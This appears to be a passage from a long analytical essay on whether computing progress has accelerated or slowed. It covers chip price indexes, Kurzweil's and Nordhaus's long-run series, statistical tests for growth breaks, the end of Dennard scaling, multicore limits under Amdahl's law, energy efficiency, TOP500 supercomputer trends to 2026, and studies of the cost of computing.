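Chip prices changed much more dramatically. Economists measure them with quality-adjusted indexes, which track what buyers pay for the same chip, or for chips with equivalent features, over time. Otherwise a new processor that costs as much as last year's model but runs twice as fast would count as no price change at all. For microprocessors, such an index shows the following:

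| Period | Average price fall per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 to 1994 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1994 to 2001 | 63% | 8 months |
| 2001 to 2004 | about 40% | 16 months |

Statistical tests for the most likely dates of a change in how fast processor prices fell find breaks in 1994 and 2001. In 2001 the economist Dale Jorgenson attributed the faster fall to the shorter interval between nodes. The timing fits if the interval shortened in the mid-1990s. If it shortened in 1998, prices began falling faster several years too early for this explanation. The size of the change is a bigger problem for it, since two-year nodes lower the cost of a transistor by about 30% a year and processor prices were falling by 63% a year.

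Some of the fall in microprocessor prices may reflect lower profits rather than better technology. *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe, 2002) found that Intel's markups on microprocessors had shrunk substantially. Competition from AMD, Intel's main rival, is one likely cause. Profit margins can shrink only so far, so a price fall that depends on them cannot continue at the same rate.

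Margins matter most for memory. A later breakdown, based on the accounts of Micron, the largest American producer, attributes most of the faster price fall after 1995 to a swing in margins, as high profits gave way to a glut. But Micron's cost per transistor also fell faster, which is consistent with shorter node intervals. For processors, changes in margin and in cost per transistor together explain only about a quarter of the faster price fall. The remainder probably includes measurement error and real improvements that a transistor count misses, such as on-chip cache and faster connections to the rest of the computer.

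The slower price fall after 2001 is even weaker evidence about technology. New nodes still arrived every two years, and Intel's figures for its leading high-volume processors show production cost per transistor falling by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005, with no change in trend in 2001. Intel's margins also recovered from a low in 2001.

The starting date also matters, because a series of memory prices that begins in 1985 shows a striking acceleration in the 1990s, while one that begins in 1974 shows a return to the earlier rate of decline. In Flamm's figures, DRAM chip prices fell 46% a year from 1974 to 1980 and 43% a year from 1980 to 1985. The decline then slowed to 25% and later 17% a year during a decade in which the United States and Europe had trade disputes with Asian producers, before returning to 46% a year from 1995 to 1999.

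## The claim that the growth rate itself rises, and its statistical tests

Growth rates for chips have changed in steps. Chip complexity grew more slowly after 1975, and new process nodes came faster in the 1990s. The claim that the growth rate keeps rising relies on longer data series, which begin with mechanical calculators and track computing power per dollar across technologies.

### The case for a rising rate

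In *What Next?* (1999), Jim Gray multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that machines that handled longer numbers scored higher, and divided the result by the price of a system for three years. He drew three slopes through the series, with doubling times of seven years before transistors, 2.3 years with separate transistors and one year from 1985. These correspond to yearly growth of 10%, 35% and 100%. Gray thought progress seemed to be accelerating, though he noted that some people expected it to stop soon.

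The last slope may not be comparable with the others. Gray attributed the yearly doubling since 1985 to hardware improving by 60% a year and software by 40%. Hardware alone would have doubled about every 18 months. If the two earlier slopes measure only hardware, the comparable doubling times are 7, 2.3 and 1.5 years, so growth still accelerated, but by less.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil replaced the three slopes with one curve. He plotted instructions per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, for 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century. On a logarithmic chart, the points curved upward. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

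The machines belong to five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes), vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a sixth technology, probably three-dimensional circuits, to continue the curve.

He fitted this formula to the twentieth-century data, where S is calculations per second per $1,000:

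log10(S) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The accelerating-growth model gives a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900 and 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000. Its doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000, halving about every 57 years. At that rate, the doubling time should be under eleven months by 2026.

This acceleration is much smaller than the one in the essay's best-known claim, where Kurzweil wrote that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. His evidence for that larger acceleration is a list of milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, which have no common unit.

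### Successive S-curves and Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil's explanation starts from the S-curve, in which a technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as it uses up its potential. Engineers then switch to another technology, which begins its own S-curve, and growth continues.

A chain of S-curves can sustain growth without accelerating it. Suppose each technology raises computing per dollar a thousandfold and lasts 20 years. Computing per dollar then doubles every two years on average, for as long as new technologies keep arriving. Growth accelerates only if later technologies deliver larger gains or the same gain sooner. If each technology lasted three-quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into 80 years, and growth would be hyperbolic.

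Kurzweil therefore needs a reason for later technologies to improve faster, and he finds it in feedback. Engineers use today's computers to design the next ones, and as computing becomes cheaper, people spend more on it. He put this into equations in 2001 and revised them in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be computing per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

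V = c1·W

dW/dt = c2·V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1·c2·W, which is compound growth. Better computers that help design better computers are not enough, in this model, to make the growth rate rise. Kurzweil then adds spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially and multiplies the effect of V:

N = c3·exp(c4·t)

dW/dt = c2·N·V = c1·c2·c3·exp(c4·t)·W

The growth rate of W is now c1·c2·c3·exp(c4·t), so it rises as fast as spending, and W follows a double exponential. All of the acceleration comes from rising spending. If spending levelled off, computing per dollar would return to compound growth.

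Kurzweil's 2001 essay contains an algebraic slip. He derives a formula of the form (a^(b·t))^(c·t) and calls it a double exponential. But this equals a^(b·c·t²), whose growth rate rises by a constant amount each year, while the growth rate of a double exponential rises by a constant percentage. The 2005 version corrects the slip.

A larger problem is that the model implies far more acceleration than Kurzweil's data show. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) reports that computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. Their share rose 23-fold while the capital stock was also growing. Capital is only a rough stand-in for spending, but if spending (N) rose at least 23-fold, the growth rate should have risen at least 23-fold too. In Kurzweil's fitted formula, it roughly doubles over those 55 years. A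 given amount of spending and computing must have produced much less improvement in 2000 than in 1945, and the equations have no term for this decline.

Kurzweil considered hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but rejected it because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matched the data. He suggested instead that growth depends on W·log(W), by analogy with a network whose value to each user rises with the logarithm of its size. This also gives a double exponential, which stays finite at every date, so his "singularity" is not an infinity in the mathematical sense. His predicted dates, such as 2023 for $1,000 of computing to match a human brain, are when the curve reaches particular levels.

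### Computing before the transistor

Whether computing accelerated over the whole century depends heavily on the decades before 1945, for which the data are poorest. Blaise Pascal built the first surviving calculating machine in 1642, but Nordhaus estimates that makers had produced fewer than 100 working machines by 1800. Thomas de Colmar's arithmometer, patented in 1820, was the first to sell in any number, and about 500 existed by 1865.

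Calculators spread through offices after Dorr Felt and William Burroughs introduced keyboard machines in the 1880s. Cumulative production rose from about 8,200 in 1900 to 910,000 in 1920, doubling roughly every three years. The machines improved much more slowly. In a test Burroughs's company published in 1909, a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a calculator. Herman Hollerith's punched-card tabulator, used for the 1890 census, read about one card every two seconds and could only count.

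To compare such devices with modern computers, Nordhaus gave a person with pencil and paper a speed of 1. That corresponds roughly to adding two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplying two in 80. He then chained several measures together:

- **Up to about 1944** he compared addition times. If a machine could not multiply, he assumed that its operator added repeatedly.
- **From about 1944 to the 1970s** he used an index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which combines calculation time, memory, the length of the numbers a machine handles, and the time it takes to read and write data. Knight had calibrated it on how machines performed in practice.
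- **From the 1980s** he used standard test programs, eventually the SPEC tests.

For costs, he added operating expenses to a yearly charge for the machine, with 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use.

A chain like this could accumulate large errors over a trillionfold change. As a check, Nordhaus had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell personal computer. By this direct measure, the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person at arithmetic. The chained index gave 410 billion, which is close enough to make a serious error in the total unlikely. The check covers only the two ends of the chain, so errors in the timing of growth could remain.

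The early data are much weaker. Nordhaus's assistant found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940, but Nordhaus considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates for the same machine differed by up to a factor of three. Estimates for the abacus also depend on the user's skill. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion added columns of numbers in 75 seconds on average, against 120 for the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan. The champion's time implies a speed about 4.5 times that of calculating by hand, but Japanese licensing exams suggest that a user at the lowest grade was only about 10% faster than by hand.

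From 1850 to 2006, computing per dollar improved by a factor of about 7 trillion. The switch from skilled clerks to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s contributed perhaps a factor of ten. Before the 1940s, computing productivity grew by about 3% a year, which Nordhaus thought was close to the average for the whole economy.

Individual machines improved only a little in the same years, but total capacity grew faster because businesses bought far more of them. Nordhaus estimated that American workers had about 0.001 units of computing power per hour worked in 1900 and about one unit by mid-century, a doubling every five years. By 2005 they had about a trillion units per hour worked, a doubling roughly every 17 months since 1950.

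### One break, or a curve?

Nordhaus searched for the single year that best divides his series into two trends and found 1944, though the years on either side fit almost as well. He puts average growth in computing per dollar since 1945 at 45% a year. This is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to ordinary growth of 57% a year (e^0.45 ≈ 1.57). A 2001 draft of the study gave 55% a year for 1940 to 2001, which agrees closely if that figure is an ordinary percentage.

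He also fitted a separate slope to each decade after 1945. The table shows these slopes as doubling times for computing per dollar, beside the doubling times from Kurzweil's formula at the middle of each period.

| Period | Nordhaus: years to double | Kurzweil's formula: years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | almost no growth | 4.1 in 1900, 2.4 in 1945 |
| 1945 to 1955 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955 to 1965 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
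| 1965 to 1975 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975 to 1985 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985 to 1995 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995 to 2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

If growth were accelerating continuously, the doubling time should shorten in every decade. In Nordhaus's data, the doubling time lengthened for four decades, so growth was faster from 1945 to 1955 than in any of the next three decades. It dropped sharply in the mid-1980s and then lengthened slightly. Only the changes of 1945 and 1985 are clearly larger than the statistical noise.

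Two breaks describe the series better than one break or a smooth curve. A single break followed by a constant growth rate captures the largest change but misses the second jump. Computing per dollar doubled about every 1.9 years from 1945 to 1980 and every 1.1 years after that.

The second jump may partly reflect a change in how performance was measured. Nordhaus's sources moved from instruction counts to test programs in the 1980s, close to the break in 1985. The mix of machines also changed. The typical machine in his sample had half as much memory in the 1980s as in the 1970s, which suggests that small computers were replacing large ones in the data. But growth is also faster after the mid-1980s in Gray's series and in the processor scores that Hennessy and Patterson collected, so the change in measurement probably does not explain all of the jump. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown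 of the 1960s and 1970s.

The sources disagree most about the period before 1945. Gray has computing per dollar doubling every seven years, Kurzweil has it doubling every three, and Nordhaus's trend line for those years is nearly flat. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would be an improvement of about 10,000 times, but in Nordhaus's data the typical cost of computing fell less than fourfold between 1900–1939 and the 1940s. Part of the gap may arise because Kurzweil divided by the price of the machine, while Nordhaus included the cost of running it, such as the wages of the clerk who operated a desk calculator. Kurzweil's early figures make the century look like one rising curve, while Nordhaus's show a flat stretch followed by a sudden start.

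### Six long series

Bela Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer, Jessika Trancik and John Paul Gonzales formally tested for acceleration, using a database that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of MIT had compiled in 2006. The database has six series: data storage per unit of volume, transmission speed, calculations per second, and the same three measures per dollar. Five reach back to the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee had assumed that each series grew at a constant percentage rate.

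Nagy and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve:

y = [1 + λ·(α + β·t)]^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes compound growth. Growth slows if λ is positive and is hyperbolic if λ is negative. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time falls by a constant amount each year until it reaches zero at the date of the singularity. If λ is −0.1, for example, the doubling time falls by 0.07 years every year, so a doubling time of four years would reach zero in 58 years.

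They also allowed for errors that persist over time. If one record-setting machine lies above the trend, the next one probably does too, so treating the two as independent evidence would overstate the certainty of the result. With this allowance, λ was still negative and statistically significant in all six series. The researchers considered the dates of the singularities too uncertain to be meaningful.

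They then compared four curves: the simple exponential, the hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential, and two exponential segments joined at a break. A curve with more adjustable parameters almost always fits better, so they scored the curves with the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for each parameter, about 3.9 with 50 data points. The two-segment curve has six parameters, the hyperbola and the double exponential have five, and the simple exponential has four.

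Despite its higher penalty, the two-segment curve scored better than the hyperbola in all six series except transmission speed. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four of the six. The differences were too small to rank these three curves, but a separate test rejected the simple exponential in favour of two segments in every series.

The data rule out a constant growth rate from the nineteenth century to the early 2000s, but they don't show whether growth sped up gradually or all at once. The failure to reject super-exponential growth adds little to the case for continuous acceleration, because tests on the same data also failed to reject a single break. Nagy and colleagues objected to the two-segment curve because growth that changes pace once can do so again, which makes the curve a poor guide to the future. That is a fair objection to using the curve for forecasts,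 but it doesn't help determine whether past growth sped up gradually.

The test against two segments also rejects the simple exponential somewhat too easily. The break can fall in any year, and a search over many years will find one that improves the fit by chance, even in data with no break. Nagy and colleagues treated the date as an ordinary parameter, which makes the rejection look stronger than it is. The test against the hyperbola, which has no break date, also rejected the simple exponential.

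The evidence for acceleration depends heavily on the oldest data points. If a series is flat before the Second World War and grows steadily afterwards, it curves upward overall, and a hyperbola can fit that curve quite well. Dropping the data from before 1945 would show whether doubling times kept shrinking afterwards, but Nagy and colleagues did not run this test. Nordhaus's decade-by-decade figures, which cover only computing, are the closest substitute. They show a single jump in the growth rate, not a steady decline in doubling times.

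The series also contain only records, meaning machines that outperformed everything before them. This avoids tracking every product, but it makes the early slope depend on whether historians found the record-holders. The recent records for raw speed include supercomputers, so part of the growth comes from buyers paying for larger machines. The three per-dollar series avoid that problem, and tests on them also reject the simple exponential.

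### Which machines make the curve

In 2002, Ilkka Tuomi, then a visiting scientist at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had already disputed the evidence for regular growth. Tuomi argued that Moore's law had never described microelectronics accurately, and that it became popular partly because people could redefine it and choose data that fit. One of his examples is the last point on Moore's 1975 graph, a memory chip with 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components but treated it as having 64,000 in his calculations. Moore had also switched from counting components on the cheapest chips to counting them on the most complex ones, and on his 1979 graph most of Intel's chips were below the line by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

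In his 2003 reply, Kurzweil compared a 1967 computer with a recent one but did not address the choice of data. Tuomi's examples come from component counts within a single technology. They undermine the idea that chips followed a precise law, but they do not show whether computing per dollar sped up between 1900 and 2000.

The objection about selection does apply to Kurzweil's 49 machines. He chose famous ones, and a computer often becomes famous because it was ahead of its time. The type of machine also matters. By Nordhaus's figures, an IBM supercomputer of 2002 cost about 34 times as much per operation as a Dell personal computer of 2004, a gap of five doublings. Two years of normal progress would account for fewer than two of them. A series that moves from large machines to small ones can therefore gain about three doublings with no improvement in technology, and Kurzweil's list moves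 this way, from mainframes to personal computers.

The measured rate of improvement can differ between tests even when the machines are the same. Nordhaus compared two sets of test programs on 30 personal computers from late 1998 to late 1999. Performance per dollar rose by 46% a year on one and 27% on the other, and the publishers could not explain why. The doubling times are 1.8 and 2.9 years, a wider gap than the one between Kurzweil's second and third periods.

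The list of technologies is also a choice. Kurzweil counts five, Nordhaus has seven stages starting with manual calculation, and Gray has three slopes. Such lists are drawn up in hindsight from the technologies that succeeded. This is reasonable for tracing the best computing a dollar could buy at each date, since failed technologies never provided it. It is a weaker basis for claiming that a successor always arrives in time, because four successful transitions are weak evidence about whether a fifth will succeed.

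In *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth* (2017), Peter Denning and Ted Lewis gave a different reason to expect further growth. They distinguished between chips, whole computer systems and the communities that adopt those systems. A system can keep getting faster after its chips have stopped, because designers can make many processors work in parallel. Users can also move to another technology when one nears its limits. By Nordhaus's rough conversion, parallel design made IBM's Blue Gene/L, the fastest supercomputer of 2006, about 53,000 times as powerful as the best personal computer in his data. Each of Blue Gene/L's 131,072 processors was less than half as fast as that personal computer.

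This argument is about whether growth can continue, and it does not require the growth rate to rise. A parallel machine with twice as many chips of the same kind is twice as fast but costs roughly twice as much, so computing per dollar, the quantity on Gray's and Kurzweil's charts, stays about the same.

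## The end of rising clock speeds and the slowdown after 2004

Processor clock speeds grew almost 40% a year from 1986 to 2003 and less than 2% a year from then until the late 2010s, according to *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), the opening chapter of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook. The doubling time rose from about two years to at least 35. If clock speeds had kept growing 40% a year from the 3.4 gigahertz of Intel's Prescott in 2004, a 2026 processor would run at about 5,600 gigahertz.

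Transistors continued to shrink after 2004, but voltage almost stopped falling because of leakage current. Dennard's rules require voltage to fall with every shrink.

### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a level called the threshold voltage. Below that level, an energy barrier in the channel holds electrons back. Heat gives the electrons a range of energies, however, and a few always have enough to cross. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so a transistor that is switched off leaks a current of

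leakage = I0 × 10^(−Vth/S)

Here Vth is the threshold voltage, and I0 is about one microampere per micrometre of transistor width. S is the cut in threshold voltage that makes leakage ten times larger. In an ideal transistor, S equals (kT/q) × ln 10, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts, so S is about 60 millivolts, and shrinking the transistor does not change it.

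Real transistors do worse, because the gate controls the barrier imperfectly. The National Research Council allows for this by multiplying S by about 1.3. Chips also run hot, which raises S further. At 100°C, S is 96 millivolts, close to the council's working figure of 100.

Early thresholds were around 800 millivolts. With S at 100 millivolts, a chip with 100 million transistors, each a micrometre wide, would leak a total of one microampere at that threshold. It would leak 10 milliamperes at 400 millivolts, which is still negligible, but one ampere at 200. Engineers could therefore lower the threshold for years while leakage stayed negligible, but further reductions quickly made it significant. By the 90-nanometre node, leakage had begun to affect the power use of whole chips, and manufacturers nearly stopped lowering voltages.

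They could not lower the supply voltage and keep the threshold fixed without slowing the transistor, because the current it delivers when on depends roughly on the gap between the two voltages. With a supply of 1,000 millivolts and a threshold of 300, the gap is 700. Lowering the supply to 700 millivolts shrinks the gap to 400 and cuts the current by more than 40%. Raising the threshold reduces leakage but requires a higher supply voltage to recover the lost speed, which increases the energy used each time the transistor switches. According to the council, a chip of a given speed uses the least power when leakage is about 30% of the power spent on switching.

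Chilling the chip would help, because S is proportional to temperature, but refrigerating a home or office computer costs far more than it saves. Designers also could not keep letting chips run hotter, as they had in the 1990s. The council puts the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts per chip, and processors had reached it by the early 2000s.

### What a shrink achieves at a fixed voltage

Under Dennard's rules, shrinking a transistor by a factor of 1.4 cuts the energy of one switching operation by a factor of 2.8. If the voltage stays the same, only the capacitance falls, so the energy falls by a factor of 1.4. The table shows the effect on a chip whose area stays the same.

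| After one shrink by 1.4 | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage fixed, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of transistors | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power if the whole chip is active | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |
| Share of the chip that the old power can run | 100% | 50% | 71% |
| Work per second at the old power | × 2.8 | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |

If voltage and power are fixed, a faster clock does not increase the total work a chip can do, because less of the chip can run at once. If a new node arrives every two years and voltage stays fixed, operations per joule double every four years, compared with every 16 months under Dennard's rules.

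Engineers call the part of a chip that must stay unpowered "dark silicon". If a chip could run in full at 45 nanometres, then five shrinks later, at about 8 nanometres, the same power would run only 18% of it at the same clock speed. In 2011 several research groups projected that between 50% and 80% of a chip might be dark at 8 nanometres, depending on its design and the program it was running. The dark part can change. A processor can slow down or switch off idle cores and use the power for busy ones, and designers can add specialised circuits that run only when a program needs them.

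### Several cores instead of one faster processor

A core is a complete processor that shares a chip with others. Researchers had argued for chips with several cores since the mid-1990s, but the idea attracted little interest while single processors were improving by more than 50% a year. The case for it grew much stronger once power became the limit, because fast processors use energy less efficiently than slower ones.

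The National Research Council illustrates this with two Intel processors, the i486 of 1989 and the Pentium 4 of 2000. If both were built with the same transistors, the Pentium 4 would be about six times as fast but would use 23 times as much power, or about four times as much energy per instruction. Across Intel's designs from that period, power use rose in proportion to performance raised to the exponent 1.73. At that rate, a core with half the speed needs only 30% of the power, so the power that runs one fast core can run 3.3 slower ones, which together do 1.66 times as much work.

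*The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* (Hennessy, 2019) attributes a roughly millionfold gain in microprocessor throughput over about 40 years to four sources. Clock speed rose from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz, wider data paths contributed a factor of about 4, executing more instructions per clock cycle contributed 10 to 20, and multiple cores contributed 32. Clock speed accounts for about ten of the roughly twenty-one doublings and cores for five, so when clock speeds levelled off, processors lost the source of about half of their past growth.

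### Amdahl's law

Extra cores speed up a program only if it can be divided among them. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part that must run in sequence sets a limit. If s is that part's share of the running time on one core, then n cores give

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a program needs 100 seconds on one core, and 10 of those seconds are work that must run in sequence, eight cores cut the other 90 seconds to 11.25. The program then takes 21.25 seconds, a speed-up of 4.7. On 32 cores it takes 12.8 seconds, a speed-up of 7.8. With unlimited cores it would still take 10 seconds, so the speed-up can never exceed 10.

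Each time the number of cores doubles, this program speeds up by a smaller percentage. Going from one core to two makes it 82% faster, from four to eight 53%, and from 16 to 32 only 22%.

Even if only 1% of a program must run in sequence, 64 cores run it only about 39 times faster than one core would. Nearly 40% of the chip's capacity goes unused, and idle cores still draw power unless the chip shuts them off.

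Amdahl's formula assumes a task of fixed size, but some tasks gain parallel work as they grow. A weather model can use a finer grid, and a data centre can serve thousands of separate users. Additional cores remained useful for much longer in these tasks than in one person's word processor.

### Single processors

Hennessy and Patterson's figures, based on the SPEC integer benchmarks, show the change most clearly. The 2019 edition of their textbook lowers its estimate of yearly growth before the mid-1980s to 22%. The doubling times here are calculated from the yearly rates.

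| Period | Growth in single-processor performance per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 22% | 3.5 |
| 1986 to 2003 | 52% | 1.7 |
| 2003 to 2011 | 23% | 3.3 |
| 2011 to 2015 | under 12% | over 6 |
| 2015 to about 2018 | 3.5% | 20 |

From 2003 to 2018, these rates compound to an improvement of at most about 9 times. At 52% a year, the improvement would have been more than 500 times. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* attributes the slowdown after 2003 to power limits and to a shortage of instructions that a processor can run at the same time, and the slowdown after 2011 partly to Amdahl's law.

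The later scores may even overstate the performance of single processors, because since 2007 the fastest results have used compilers that automatically spread a program over several cores, usually four. On the other hand, the 3.5% rate covers only about three years, too short a period to establish a trend.

### Operations per joule

Growth in energy efficiency slowed less than growth in single-processor performance. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) found that the number of operations computers performed per unit of electricity at full speed had doubled about every 1.57 years for more than six decades. In 2016, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at the chipmaker AMD, revised this finding in the trade magazine *Electronic Design*, reporting that efficiency had doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000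 but only about every 2.6 years since. At the old rate, efficiency grows about 80-fold in a decade, compared with about 14-fold at the new rate.

Such a break is easy to miss in a long series. Between 2000 and 2009, a doubling time of 2.6 years gives 3.5 doublings, while 1.57 years gives 5.7. The difference is only about two doublings out of about forty, so a single straight line still fits the series well.

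The slower rate was still better than the four-year doubling that comes from shrinking transistors at a fixed voltage, because voltage stopped falling only gradually and designers found other savings, such as using more cores at lower speeds.

Naffziger and Koomey also argued that full speed was the wrong measure for most computers, which run at their peak only 1% to 2% of the time. In AMD's notebook processors, efficiency in typical use doubled about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016, close to the old rate. Server efficiency in the same period doubled every 2.9 years at full speed and every 1.7 years at the light loads common in company data centres.

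Most of the gain in typical use came from wasting less power while idle. For example, a laptop that draws 20 watts during the 2% of the time it is busy and 5 watts when idle averages 5.3 watts. If engineers cut idle power to half a watt, the average drops to 0.9 watts, a sixfold improvement, even though each calculation uses as much energy as before. But removing the remaining idle power would only lower the average to 0.4 watts. That is why Naffziger and Koomey expected this source of growth to run out. Cutting idle power also does little for operators such as Google and Amazon, whose servers are busy much more of the time.

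### Supercomputers

Growth in supercomputer performance slowed about a decade later than growth in single processors. Erich Strohmaier, one of the compilers of the TOP500 list, told Data Center Knowledge that performance had grown about 80% a year until June 2013 and then dropped abruptly to about 40%. The doubling time rose from 1.2 years to 2.1. Data Center Knowledge also reported a thousandfold increase between 2002 and 2013, which implies slightly faster growth of 87% a year. At 40%, the same increase takes about 20 years.

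The delay probably has two causes. Supercomputer programs already ran in parallel, so adding cores directly made them faster. Dennard scaling also faded gradually, with the sharpest decline between about 2007 and 2012. Growth was roughly exponential before and after 2013, so the growth rate dropped once rather than falling continuously.

More recent growth has been uneven. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reports that the combined speed of all 500 machines rose from 14.99 exaflop/s (billion billion operations per second) in November 2025 to 18.74 in June 2026. By November 2026 the total had reached 19.57, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). It grew 31% over the year, but only 4.4% between June and November.

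LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that entered the list in June 2026 at 2.198 exaflop/s, accounts for nearly half of the year's increase. Without it, the total would have grown about 16%. LineShine also shows how far supercomputers have moved away from fast clocks. Its processors run at 1.55 gigahertz, less than half the speed of Prescott in 2004, but it has 13.8 million cores. TOP500 (2026) gives its theoretical peak as 2.736 exaflop/s, which works out to 128 operations per core per tick.

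LineShine is faster than the machine it displaced, El Capitan in California, but less efficient. It performs about 52 billion operations per joule, while El Capitan, which uses accelerator chips, performs 61 billion.

The standstill in late 2026 is weak evidence of a slowdown in technology. Only 27 new machines joined the November TOP500 list, the fewest since the list began in 1993. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that AI data centres were buying up the chips and memory that supercomputers need. The owners of these data centres seldom submit machines to the list, so the TOP500 total covers a shrinking share of the world's computing.

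The list is also an imperfect guide to useful speed. Its test program, Linpack, solves dense systems of equations, which have few zero coefficients. Scientific simulations more often involve sparse systems, whose coefficients are mostly zeros, and spend much of their time moving data. On a test designed to resemble these simulations, machines have averaged 2.3% of their theoretical peak speed, compared with 72% on Linpack.

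### The price of computing

AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), from a research project on the future of AI, estimated that the price of computing had fallen by a factor of ten about every four years over the previous quarter-century, which means computing per dollar doubled every 1.2 years. In the years up to 2017, the same fall was taking 10 to 16 years, a doubling time of 3 to 5 years. The estimate uses the advertised speeds of graphics chips, which then offered the most arithmetic per dollar. Archived scores from the test program Passmark gave a similar doubling time of 3.7 years. Neither series slowed further between 2011 and 2017.

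The older trend was based on different machines and measures, so part of the difference may not be real. *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* (Grace, 2017) noted that recent prices were often much lower than the old trend predicted, which is odd if progress had slowed. Grace suspected errors in converting between measures and called the conclusion tentative.

The economists Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton disagree with the usual account of a slowdown after 2004. Their paper *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 by matching processors' SPEC scores to their prices. They argued that the long-run decline in the cost of computing slowed only from the mid-2010s.

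Coyle and Hampton's case depends on counting all the computing power a buyer can use. SPEC publishes "speed" scores, for the time a computer takes to finish one task, and "rate" scores, for how many tasks it finishes in a given time. Speed scores began to improve more slowly around 2005, but rate scores, which reflect the benefit of multiple cores, improved at about the old pace until around 2015. Coyle and Hampton also added graphics chips, which many organisations were using for machine learning by then. They had no data on how much of the world's computing ran on these chips, so they tried several assumptions. In one version, the share starts at 1% in 2006 and grows 30% a year, reaching about half. In another, it follows the share in the TOP500.

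They fitted separate rates to three periods and printed them as percentages, but the numbers are base-10 logarithms. Their "19.5%" a year, for example, is an ordinary fall of 36%. Converted into the time it takes for cost to halve, their results are as follows:

| Years for the cost of computing to halve | 2000 to 2005 | 2005 to 2015 | 2015 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors, whole-number rate test | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
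| Processors, whole-number speed test | 2.7 | 4.8 | about 12, very uncertain |
| Processors, average of four tests | 1.5 | 3.4 | 21 |
| With graphics chips, TOP500 share | 1.6 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| With graphics chips, share growing 30% a year | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The figures support part of their argument. If graphics chips spread quickly, the slowdown after 2015 almost disappears. The 21-year figure for processors alone also overstates the problem, because costs rose on one of the four tests, possibly due to AI demand and pandemic shortages. The other three tests average just under eight years.

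But the table contradicts the claim that the decline in costs did not slow before the mid-2010s. In every row, the halving time increased by at least three-quarters after 2005, and Coyle and Hampton found this change statistically significant on three of the four processor tests. A halving time of about three years is also not typical of the long-run trend. In Nordhaus's series, costs fell that slowly in only one decade after 1945, 1975 to 1985. The comparison is inexact because Nordhaus priced whole computers and Coyle and Hampton priced chips.

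Their own dates for the slowdown also vary. The journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), moves it to 2010, and a blog post by Hampton (2023) describes a slight slowdown "around 2010". Their method cannot determine the date, because they fixed the breaks at 2005 and 2015 in advance instead of searching for the years that fit best.

Cloud computing, the other addition, provides little evidence of steady technological progress. In Britain, the price of renting computing from Amazon fell fastest around late 2013, when competitors entered the market, and more slowly after the mid-2010s. Some of the fall may reflect thinner profit margins, as with microprocessors in the 1990s.

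### Why transistor counts kept doubling

Leakage limits how many transistors can switch at once, but it does not stop manufacturers from printing more of them. Printing finer lines depends on optics, materials and defect control, and engineers kept improving all three after voltage stopped falling. Smaller transistors still cost less to make, so companies had a reason to keep shrinking them even without the gain in speed.

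Chip designers could use the additional transistors in ways that need little power. In a block of cache memory, only the few cells that the processor is reading or writing are active at any moment. Extra cores and specialised circuits can stay off until a program needs them. A transistor count includes idle transistors as well as active ones. Over five shrinks at a fixed voltage, the number of transistors on a chip of constant size rises 32-fold, while the work the chip can do with the same power rises less than sixfold.

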